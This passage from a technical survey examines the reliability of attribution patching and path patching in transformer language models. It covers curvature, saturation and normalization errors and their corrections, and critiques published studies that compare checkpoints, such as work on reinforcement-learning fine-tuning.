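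Cancellation can also cause false negatives. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect through later layers of $-0.90$, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. If the overstatement is 12%, the estimate is $-0.008$, which has the wrong sign. A slight change in curvature between checkpoints could therefore make the head's effect seem to appear, vanish or change sign.

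AtP\* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. The three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates improved most had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The two high ratios fit the explanation, but any cancellation in the neuron with no direct effect must have been between indirect paths. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit because the cancellation often depends on the prompt. The absolute values are a drawback when comparing checkpoints because they hide whether a head has gone from supporting an answer to opposing it.

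Normalization layers cause errors when a patch is large. In the two-head model, where corrupting head A flips its output from $(3,0)$ to $(-3,0)$, attribution patching gave $-1.344$, but the exact effect is $-1.2$. The stream has length 5 before and after the patch, so holding the normalization scale fixed when computing the gradient gives the exact value, $-6\times0.2=-1.2$. If the corrupted output were $(2.9,0)$ instead, the ordinary gradient would be closer. The exact effect would be $-0.0226$, and the estimates would be $-0.0224$ with the ordinary gradient and $-0.02$ with the fixed scale.

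Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed a model that was just a single normalization layer. Fixing the scale helps if the patch turns the vector without changing its length, and it nearly always helps if the turn is more than 60 degrees, but it often hurts when the patch is small. They therefore expected fixing the scale to help with patches to the whole residual stream, but not with patches to single heads.

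The AtP\* paper mainly tests how little compute the method needs to find the most important components, with exact patching used afterward to remove false positives. It does not evaluate how close the estimated effect sizes are to the exact ones. Comparing checkpoints requires accurate effect sizes, so good results on finding components don't show that AtP\* is accurate enough for that comparison.

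### A saturated output probability

The metric can also saturate. Suppose only two answers are possible and a head adds 2 to the logit difference between them. In one checkpoint the total logit difference is 2, and in another it is 6. Corrupting the head removes its contribution, so the difference falls from 2 to 0 in the first checkpoint and from 6 to 4 in the second. With a logit difference of $d$, the log-probability of the right answer is $-\ln(1+e^{-d})$. The table gives each effect as a drop:

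| | Logit difference of 2 | Logit difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect on the logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Exact effect on the log-probability | 0.566 | 0.016 |
| Gradient estimate on the log-probability | 0.238 | 0.005 |
| Gradient averaged over five points | 0.492 | 0.013 |

The exact effect on the log-probability is 36 times smaller in the second checkpoint. This drop comes entirely from the metric, because exact patching involves no approximation. The gradient estimate is 48 times smaller, so the approximation adds a further factor of 1.33. The approximation doesn't get much worse as the logit difference grows. At very large logit differences, the estimate levels off at about 31% of the exact effect, while both keep shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit.

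Averaging the gradient over several points along the patch corrects most of the approximation error, but the score still falls by a factor of 38. Measuring the logit difference instead removes both the error and the drop here, because the head contributes 2 to the logit difference in both checkpoints and the gradient is exact.

In a real model the logit difference still depends on everything between the head and the output, so some curvature remains. Zhang and Wang tested this with neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found that the gradient's error was 33.3% for a single logit, 38.9% for the logit difference and 40.9% for the log-probability. These differences are small because each percentage is relative to the exact effect on the same metric, so they wouldn't show a 36-fold drop like the one in the example.

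Kramár and colleagues used log-probability as the metric in most of their experiments. They point out that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, a choice that may not be meaningful when several answers are plausible. For Pythia-12B, the ranking of components was about as accurate with other metrics. But saturation shrinks many scores together, which can preserve the ranking within one model while making comparisons of score sizes between two checkpoints unreliable.

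The estimate also depends on which prompt the gradient comes from. In the first checkpoint, the gradient at the corrupted end of the patch, where the logit difference is 0, gives an estimate of 1.0 for the same exact effect of 0.566. So attribution patching can underestimate an effect when corrupting a clean run and overestimate it when restoring a corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* did noticeably worse on the Mary-and-John task when restoring, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

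### Errors across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang ran the broadest test, comparing gradient estimates with exact patching on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. Besides the Mary-and-John task, they used factual completion and "greater-than", where the model must continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The metric was the log-probability of the correct token.

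The error measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of all the exact scores. An error of 20% means the estimates for those five heads were off, on average, by a fifth of the difference between the highest and lowest exact scores.

| Model | Mary-and-John | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
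| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The 7.4% is the least reliable figure. Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, so the greater-than task fits this model poorly, and they leave out most other methods for that model and task. Without that figure, the errors range from 14.8% to 68.7%. They vary more by task than by model. On the Mary-and-John task, the errors for five quite different models are within 8 percentage points of each other.

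Errors this uneven could be mistaken for an effect of training. On the greater-than task, the error is 25 points higher for GPT-2 small than for Llama-3.1-8B. If the errors for two checkpoints differed that much, the scores of the top heads could shift by about a quarter of the whole range with no change in their exact effects. Zhang and Wang did not compare checkpoints of one model, though. Two such checkpoints share an architecture and usually most of their weights, so their errors are probably more alike than those of GPT-2 and Llama, but how much more alike is unknown.

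Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small shows how a comparison between checkpoints could mislead. Over 50 Mary-and-John prompts, its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174, ranking it 27th. If further training made the later layers' response to this head linear without changing its exact effect, the head would rise 20 places in the attribution ranking. A researcher might then wrongly report that training had increased its role in the task.

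### Detecting and correcting the curvature

Computing the curvature term doesn't require the full Hessian. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, and the dot product of that with $\delta$ gives the curvature along the patch. In practice the whole calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. Zhang and Wang use the result to flag unreliable estimates, with the reliability score

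$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The score is the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate, so a high value suggests that the estimate is unreliable. In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were off by more than half. L4H11 scored 1.32, well above that threshold. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by more than half, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard. When comparing checkpoints, it makes sense to run exact patching on any head flagged in either one, because a head's estimate can be reliable in one checkpoint and unreliable in the other.

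Adding the curvature term to the estimate also corrects part of the error. It raises L4H11's score from 0.174 to 0.404, which moves the head to 12th place, and the 20 highest-ranked heads then match those from exact patching. In the saturation example, it raises the estimate from 0.238 to 0.448, while the exact effect is 0.566.

The correction can also overshoot, because the curvature at one end of a long patch may differ from the curvature along the rest of it. For head A in the two-head model, the correction moves the estimate from $-1.344$ to $-2.22$, much further from the exact $-1.2$. Dividing the patch into five steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each step gives $-1.22$. In Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, the one-step correction also raised the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

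Elsewhere on the Mary-and-John task, five steps cut the error from 18.1% to 3.0% in GPT-2 small and from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is strong evidence that curvature causes most of the error on that task.

It hardly helped on factual completion. In Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.7% to 64.4%. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the whole patch and should converge on the exact effect, still had an error of 63.9% with ten points. Ten points may be too few, although on Pythia-410M's Mary-and-John prompts the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Something other than curvature may therefore cause much of the error on factual completion, perhaps a mismatch between the quantities that the two procedures measure. Until someone explains this, the factual errors are weak evidence about the Taylor term.

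### Attribution patching without normalization layers

The copy of GPT-2 small without normalization layers lets researchers test one source of curvature separately. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the normalization-free copy. They used 480 Mary-and-John prompts, each paired with versions that cover every order of the names.

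One test patched the whole residual stream before each layer, one token position at a time. Attribution patching is known to be inaccurate there, and many researchers attributed this to the normalization layers. A normalization layer's output doesn't depend on the length of the residual stream vector, so the gradient vanishes for any patch parallel to that vector.

For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the normalization-free copy's total from the control's. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error. The mean over layers was $-0.026$, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

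This fits the curvature account quite well. The Hessian in the error term covers the whole computation after the patch, including attention softmaxes, products of queries and keys, and the curved activation functions in the MLP layers. Removing one source of curvature leaves the others, and could even raise the total error, because curvature terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel. Similarly, when Edin and colleagues changed the backward pass, holding the normalization scale constant and correcting for double counting in products helped considerably more together than either did alone. However, the normalization result comes from only one small model and one task, and normalization might matter more elsewhere.

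The original and the control also allow a comparison between checkpoints, which Zhang and Wang's study lacks. Baroni and colleagues report very similar attribution patching results for all three models. This is some evidence that a few hundred training steps on familiar text leave the errors roughly unchanged. The results offer little evidence about instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which could change attention and the sharpness of the output much more.

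### Other remedies

Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time with ten points per head, takes more computation than exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, so it is useful mainly as a check on other methods.

EAP-IG avoids this extra computation because each point on its path between the two prompts provides gradients for every edge at once. But all components change together along that path, so the scores include interactions between components and don't converge on the effect of patching one component alone. If training strengthens another head, EAP-IG can give an unchanged head a different score even if the integral is computed exactly.

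*RelP* (2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing credit back through a network. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with 100 Mary-and-John prompts per model, its scores correlated better with exact patching than those from ordinary attribution patching. The improvement was clearest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, so the method is less useful for comparing attention heads. Scores can also correlate highly with exact patching but have the wrong overall scale, which matters when comparing checkpoints.

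GIM, the method from Edin and colleagues, modifies the backward pass in three ways to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components at once. It computes softmax gradients as if attention were more evenly spread, which restores some of the gradient that self-repair removes. It also holds the normalization scale fixed and divides gradients by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same input.

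*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which measures some errors directly. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method runs exact patching on a small sample of components and adds the sample's median error to all the other estimates. It uses the rest of the budget for exact patching of the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely into exact patching of the components with the largest estimates.

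The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction raised the error in eight of nine settings. A researcher who runs exact patching on only the top heads can't assume the remaining heads have similar errors.

Errors also recur across prompts. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well. Averaging over more prompts therefore won't remove these errors. A difference between two checkpoints can have a narrow confidence interval and still come entirely from approximation error.

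Because the errors recur, Guided-AP can fit a correction for each head on a few prompts and apply it to the average over many others. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it by 52% on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason for the increase is selection bias, because they had measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was large. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error. For example, if a head's estimates are 0.10 too low on average, adding 0.25 leaves them 0.15 too high.

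The same condition applies to reusing a correction from one checkpoint in another. If fine-tuning halves a head's average error, the old correction leaves the new score as far off as it was uncorrected, but in the opposite direction. If training reverses the error's sign, the old correction makes the error larger. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between prompts but not between checkpoints, so it would be safer to measure a fresh sample in each checkpoint.

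### Why head-level and edge-level tests disagree

The ranking of the methods depends on the test. Edin and colleagues report that GIM has the best results on the circuit-localization part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well methods find the connections behind a behavior. Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on single heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the top-five error was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% without it.

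Even at head level, the result depends on the error measure. In another test by Zhang and Wang, over 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error across attention heads in general from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may improve the estimates for most heads while distorting those for the few largest. That would make it a poor choice for comparing checkpoints, since such comparisons usually focus on the largest heads.

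The benchmark scores edges in two ways, and these can disagree as well. Both involve keeping only the highest-scoring edges, at several circuit sizes. One measure is the performance that the reduced model recovers, where edges that oppose the right answer count against a circuit. It can exceed 1 if the reduced model does better than the full one. The other measure selects edges by absolute size and records how far the reduced model's behavior is from the full model's. The results for Gemma-2-2B on the Mary-and-John task, all from Zhang and Wang, show how much the order can change:

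| Method | Top-five head error (lower is better) | Edges: performance recovered (higher is better) | Edges: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 16.5% | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| One-step curvature correction | 9.1% | 1.35 | 0.0509 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 6.6% | 2.15 | 0.0544 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG for edges) | 6.6% | 3.29 | 0.0541 |
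| GIM | 25.7% | – | – |

In this setting, plain edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks last among the edge methods on recovered performance but first on distance from the full model. In the other five edge-level settings, by contrast, the five-step correction beat both plain EAP and EAP-IG on both measures.

The disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. Removing many edges at once captures interactions that scores for individual edges miss. For example, two redundant heads can each have an exact effect near zero. A method that gives both a high score would be inaccurate by the head-level test but useful for finding a circuit.

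If the question is whether one head's effect changed between checkpoints, the relevant test is how accurate gradient estimates are for single heads, and exact patching is often feasible. With 100 prompt pairs and two checkpoints of GPT-2 small, patching every head takes 28,800 forward passes, while patching every edge takes about 6.5 million.

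## Path patching: what can still differ when the intervention is exact

An exact intervention avoids the approximation error of a gradient estimate, but two checkpoints' scores may still not be comparable. A path patching score depends on the sending head, the receiving head, everything after the receiving head, the corrupted prompt and the metric. Training can therefore change the score even if the sending head stays the same.

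### One path, step by step

In GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 7 (L7H9) influences where L9H9, one of the name movers, attends. Wang and colleagues call L7H9 and three similar heads "S-inhibition heads" because they reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, "John". Let L7H9 be the sender A and L9H9 the receiver B. The path runs from A's output to B's query at the last position, and from there to the logits.

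Of the four forward passes described earlier, the first two only store activations. The other two both run on the clean prompt:

| Part of the model | Pass that computes B's new query | Pass that gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | corrupted value | clean value |
| All other heads before B | frozen at clean values | clean values |
| MLP and normalization layers between A and B | recomputed | clean values |
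| B's query | recomputed and saved | overwritten with the saved value |
| B's keys and values | not needed | clean values |
| B's attention and output, and everything after B | not needed | recomputed |

Freezing the heads of layer 8 stops them from passing A's change on to B, but the MLP layers in between still can. The last pass recomputes everything after B, so the score includes B's effect through later heads as well as its direct effect on the logits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows this procedure closely on GPT-2 medium and also recomputes the MLP layers in every pass.

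The general version from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allows a finer choice of routes. In a network where layers A and B each add their output to the stream, giving every path its own copy of the input turns the output into

$$B\big(A(x_3)+x_2\big)+A(x_1)+x_0.$$

Normally all four copies are the same prompt. Replacing $x_3$ alone with the corrupted prompt changes only what A sends to B, and replacing $x_1$ alone changes only what A sends directly to the output.

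Path patching results can depend heavily on which routes are included. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They first assumed that these heads' values depend only on a token's embedding, which explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding routes through first-layer heads that read the same token and pass it on raised the share to 86.2%. If training shifted information from the direct route to one of these indirect routes, the direct route's score would fall even though the induction head still received the same information.

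### The metric's scale

Multiplying every logit by 1.5 also multiplies every path's effect on the logit difference by 1.5. The relative change in probability that Prakash and colleagues used has the opposite problem, because it shrinks as the output saturates.

Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of metric matters when the intervention is identical. They restored the clean output of one head at a time in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small, using 500 indirect object identification prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. They patched whole heads, not paths, but the metric affects path scores in the same way.

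| Change in the corrupted prompt | Heads detected by logit difference | Heads detected by probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and the first "John" become random names | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H7, L11H10 | L9H9 |
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | the same, without L11H10 |

L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 are the three name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 are "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the first row, switching from logit difference to probability removes two of the three name movers and both negative ones from the results.

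The probability metric doesn't identify L11H10 as negative in the second row because a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, "Mary" has an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head can lower it by 0.03 at most. A head needed a score below −0.027 to count as negative, and L11H10 scored −0.022. With noise added to the second "John" instead, the average probability of "Mary" was 0.13, and L11H10 did count as negative. Training could also lower the corrupted probability from 0.13 to 0.03, and a negative head could then seem to weaken just because there was less probability left to remove.

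The detection rule can also distort the comparison, because its threshold depends on the effects of all the heads. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.05, another has 0.10 and the other 142 have none. The threshold is then about 0.02, so both heads pass. If training raises the larger effect to 0.40, the threshold rises to 0.07 and the first head no longer passes, even though its effect is unchanged. Checkpoint comparisons should therefore report the scores as well as which heads pass.

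Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead when one restores clean activations. If the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that merely broke the model's ability to distinguish the names would raise the corrupted value to 0 and seem to recover half the behavior. This false recovery can be larger in a checkpoint that is more confident on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately.

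### How far the corrupted prompt moves the model

A corrupted prompt changes only some of the information that a head carries. If the head carries more than one kind of information, its score depends on which kind the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues measured this for the four S-inhibition heads by patching all of them together from different corrupted prompts. The average logit difference was 3.55 before patching.

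| Change in the corrupted prompt | Logit difference after patching | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random names in the same pattern | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" swap places | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | −3.16 | 6.71 |

The drop varies sixfold, although the model, the heads and the clean prompts are the same. Wang and colleagues explain this with two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first appeared. A weighted sum of the two fits the results fairly well, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for name. Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0.

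Now suppose training made the model rely on both signals equally, with a weight of 1.65 each. The sum on the clean prompt would still be 3.30, but the three corruptions would disagree about what had happened:

- With random names, the predicted drop rises from 0.99 to 1.65, so the heads appear 67% more important.
- With swapped places, it falls from 4.62 to 3.30, so they appear 29% less important.
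- With "Mary" as the second name, it stays at 6.60, and nothing appears to have changed.

All three numbers are exact for their own intervention. Both checkpoints need the same corrupted prompts, but these may not disturb both models equally. It helps to use several corruptions and record how far each one moves the sender's output and the logit difference in each checkpoint. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted results corrects for the overall size of the disturbance but can't show which signal changed.

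Random noise is a riskier form of corruption. The usual method adds noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. If fine-tuning changes the embeddings, the same method produces a different amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker, so even small differences can matter.

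Noise can also disturb parts of the model that the researcher didn't mean to test. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" on clean prompts. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered essentially all of the logit difference (a fraction of 1.04) when the corruption swapped one name for another, but only 0.49 when it used noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible.

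### When the receiving head becomes more sensitive

The sender's score can also change because the receiver responds more strongly to the same input. Suppose head A's output is a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A adds 0.25 times this number directly to the logit difference. Head B reads the same number, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds the result to the logit difference. The rest of the model adds 1, and normalization has no effect.

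Patching the path from A to B makes B read 0, which lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 1.5. If training then doubles B's multiplier and changes nothing else, the same patch lowers it from 3.5 to 1.5. The last column shows what would happen if A's output had doubled instead:

| | Before training | B's multiplier doubles | A's output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's output, clean and corrupted | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
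| Path A → B → logits | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Path A → logits | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Activation patching of A | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

In both cases the score for the path through B doubles, and this is correct because breaking that connection hurts the model's performance twice as much as before. The doubling supports the claim that the model now depends more on what A sends to B, but not the claim that A sends something different or works better.

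We can tell the two cases apart here by looking at A's direct path, because it changes only when A's output does. This check is less reliable in a real model, where A may have almost no direct effect, the unembedding may have changed, or A's output may have changed only in directions that B reads.

A more dependable check is to look at the sender's output itself. For a path into B's values, the score factors into

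$$\mathrm{PP}_{A\to B}=\alpha\,\frac{\delta_A\odot g_B}{\sigma_B}\,W_VW_O\cdot\rho,$$

where $\delta_A$ is A's corrupted output minus its clean one, and $\alpha$ is B's attention to the position where A wrote. The gains $g_B$ and the scale $\sigma_B$ belong to the normalization layer before B, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are B's value and output matrices, and $\rho$ is the effective readout. The formula is exact for RMSNorm with both normalization scales fixed, if no MLP layer carries A's change to B and nothing after B responds. Only $\delta_A$ comes from A. The procedure already stores both of A's outputs, so comparing $\delta_A$ between checkpoints requires no extra passes. It does require that the two checkpoints use the same coordinates, as with the shared readouts discussed earlier.

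Paths into a query are harder to interpret because attention passes through a softmax. In the example of saturated attention above, corrupting the earlier head A lowered the later head B's attention to "Mary" from 0.953 to 0.5. If training makes another head add 3 to the same attention score, corrupting A lowers the attention only from 0.998 to 0.953. A's effect is a tenth of what it was, although neither A's output nor B's weights have changed. This could easily happen in GPT-2 small, where four S-inhibition heads write to the name movers' queries.

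Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that researchers can also use quantities inside the model as metrics, such as a name mover's attention to the right name. This removes the influence of everything after B, including the unembedding, but not the influence of changes in B's own sensitivity or in what other heads send to B.

### What freezing leaves out

Any frozen component blocks part of the effect, and the blocked part may be larger in one checkpoint than in the other. Freezing backup heads, for example, prevents them from compensating when other heads fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

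The score for a name mover's direct path to the logits excludes compensation by backup heads in later layers, because the procedure freezes all later heads, but the score for a path into a name mover's query includes it, because the last pass recomputes them. If training strengthens the backup heads, scores for paths into the name movers will fall, while the name movers' direct scores may not change. Someone comparing both kinds of score could therefore conclude that the S-inhibition heads had weakened when only the backup heads had strengthened.

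**Attention patterns.** Some researchers freeze only where heads attend, so heads can still pass on changed content. To measure how much of a patch's effect remains under this constraint, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied the whole residual stream at one position and layer from one prompt's run into another's. They then repeated the patch with every later attention pattern frozen at its unpatched values. Across 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, 90% of the summed effect on the logit difference remained when attention was frozen.

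On average, these patches act mostly through what heads copy rather than where they attend. But the figure is a ratio of totals, so it can hide large differences between tasks and positions. It also depends on what one patches. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only a single direction, trained to push the output toward the other prompt's answer, freezing attention preserved about 61% of the summed effect. For one verb in a movie review, freezing attention removed 89% of that direction's effect.

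The 0.90 share can't be used as a general correction for path patching. A query affects the output only through its head's attention pattern, so freezing B's pattern would reduce the score for the path from A to B's query to exactly zero. The six models also aren't checkpoints of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how stable the share is during training. If the share fell from 0.90 to 0.70, a score with frozen attention would drop by 22% even if the full effect stayed the same.

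**Normalization scales.** Both Wang and colleagues and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recompute normalization along the path, while DLA keeps the scale fixed. The two-head model shows why this choice matters for a comparison. Let head A write $(3,0)$ on the clean prompt and $(1,0)$ on the corrupted one, while head B still writes $(0,4)$. The second checkpoint adds the component that writes 12 in a third coordinate and multiplies the unembedding by $13/5$ to compensate. The clean logit difference is −0.2 in both. For the path from A to the logits, the scores are:

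| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization scale frozen | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Normalization scale recomputed | −0.53 | −0.41 |

When normalization is recomputed, A appears to lose about a fifth of its effect, although it writes the same vectors in both checkpoints. When the scale is frozen, its score doesn't change. But the frozen score leaves out 24% of the real effect in the first checkpoint and only 4% in the second, so it misses a real difference in how the two models respond. Frozen scores are better for testing whether a head's contribution changed, and recomputed scores are better for measuring how much the model now depends on it.

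No published study seems to run the same path-patching protocol on two checkpoints, once with frozen and once with recomputed normalization. The experiments on GPT-2 without normalization layers come close, but they tested DLA and attribution patching, not path patching. We therefore do not know how much of the change in published path scores comes from normalization. The experiment would take fairly little compute, because both versions can use the same stored activations and only the last two passes need repeating.

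## Published comparisons of checkpoints, and which findings survive the confounds

Some published comparisons of checkpoints draw conclusions from attribution scores being larger in one checkpoint than in another. Others rely only on the order of the scores, or use the scores to choose components and then test those components directly. Unless the researchers raise them, the alternative explanations below are untested inferences from the published formulas and numbers.

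### Does reinforcement learning strengthen a model's pathways?

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In three pairs, the later checkpoint came from online reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers throughout training and gets rewards for good ones. In the fourth, it came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly collected in advance.

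They scored connections with edge attribution patching (EAP), treating each attention layer as one component instead of splitting it into heads. The baseline was zero, so the score of the connection from $a$ to $b$ was

$$W_{a\to b}=-\,z_a^{\top}\,\nabla_b L,$$

where $z_a$ is the output of $a$ and $\nabla_b L$ is the gradient of the loss at the input of $b$. The loss $L$ was the model's average loss on its own written solution, cut off after a set number of tokens. "Activation intensity" is the mean absolute value of $W$ over all connections and problems, with no score normalization. For each dataset and cut-off, the researchers sampled 100 problems that both models had solved, with solutions of similar length.

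The table shows the results for the longest cut-off, which is half the average solution length. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution.

| Later checkpoint trained with | Problems | Intensity (× 0.0001) | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, online RL | MATH | 5.64 → 6.02 | 303 → 189 |
| | College Math | 5.87 → 5.99 | 331 → 212 |
| | GSM8K | 5.76 → 6.52 | 402 → 249 |
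| Mistral, online RL | MATH | 3.58 → 4.05 | 285 → 220 |
| | College Math | 3.87 → 4.47 | 254 → 222 |
| | GSM8K | 3.01 → 3.60 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | College Math | 3.71 → 3.53 | 915 → 748 |
| | GSM8K | 4.94 → 4.90 | 781 → 673 |

The analysis of the third reinforcement learning pair, based on a distilled Qwen model, ran out of memory at the longer cut-offs. At the shorter ones, the pair's intensity rose by 6% to 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning engages more internal pathways and strengthens their signals.

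Activation intensity is a product of activations and gradients, and the gradients depend on how confident the model is. If the model gives the next token of its own solution a probability of $p$, the loss has a gradient of size $1-p$ on that token's logit. The size is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.10 at 90%, so a slightly less confident model can have much higher scores throughout. A fall in a typical token's probability from 85% to 84% could account for DeepSeek-Math's 7% rise on MATH.

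Larger logits can raise or lower the score. Suppose there are two possible tokens and one component supplies the entire logit difference $d$ in favor of the token the model generated. The component's score is then $d/(1+e^d)$. Multiplying all logits by 1.5 raises the score by 27% if $d$ was 0.5, but lowers it by 40% if $d$ was 2.

Results at the shortest cut-off, 3% of the average solution length, suggest that the model's confidence strongly affects intensity in practice. Before reinforcement learning, the Mistral model's intensity on MATH was 0.000000947 at this cut-off and 0.000676 at the next, 10% of the average length, which is about 700 times as high. Activations are unlikely to grow that much within one solution. Near-certain opening tokens would explain the gap, for example if the model nearly always starts with the same phrase. Reinforcement learning also appears to almost quadruple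 the intensity at the shortest cut-off, compared with a 14% rise at the next.

The two models in a pair also wrote different solutions, so the score could change because the text changed. Scoring both checkpoints on both sets of solutions could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the checkpoint, similar to the two-by-two design for readouts. Comparing the two checkpoints' average losses, which the method already computes, would show whether confidence had changed. The zero baseline is a smaller problem. It leaves constants in the scores that could equally well be assigned to another component.

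The fall in kurtosis is better evidence. Multiplying every score by $k$ multiplies both the fourth moment and the squared variance by $k^4$, so kurtosis, which is their ratio, stays the same. Zhang and colleagues calculated kurtosis for each problem before averaging, so even a factor that varies between problems cancels. But a different solution may use different connections, so the change in text could still explain the fall. DPO also lowered kurtosis, so the effect isn't specific to online reinforcement learning.

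Their third measure, which they use as a sign of diversity, is the entropy of a histogram of all the absolute scores. At the longest cut-off on MATH, it rose from 0.271 to 0.293 for DeepSeek-Math and from 0.045 to 0.322 for Mistral. Multiplying every score by a common factor doesn't change this entropy if the histogram's bins stretch with the data, but it can if the bins are fixed. If the bins do stretch, a few extreme scores can make them so wide that all the other scores fall into one bin, which might explain why the two increases are so different.

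Zhang and colleagues argue that the internal change is real because the pattern recurs in three model families with different training data, and most exceptions disappear at longer cut-offs. They also point out that DPO, which gives a model less reason to explore new solutions, doesn't consistently raise intensity. But some exceptions aren't minor. On College Math, DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell at three of the four cut-offs and rose by only 2% at the longest.

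Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with answers sampled at a temperature of either 0.6 or 1.0. A higher temperature makes the answers more random. At 0.6, intensity reached a higher peak, kurtosis fell further, and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. They take this as evidence that stronger and more diverse pathways help cause the improvement.

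The experiment shows that the internal measures and accuracy can vary together within one model. But changing the temperature affects everything the model learns, including its confidence and the text it writes. Testing whether the pathways cause the improvement would require intervening on the pathways themselves.

### Which checkpoint does a feature belong to?

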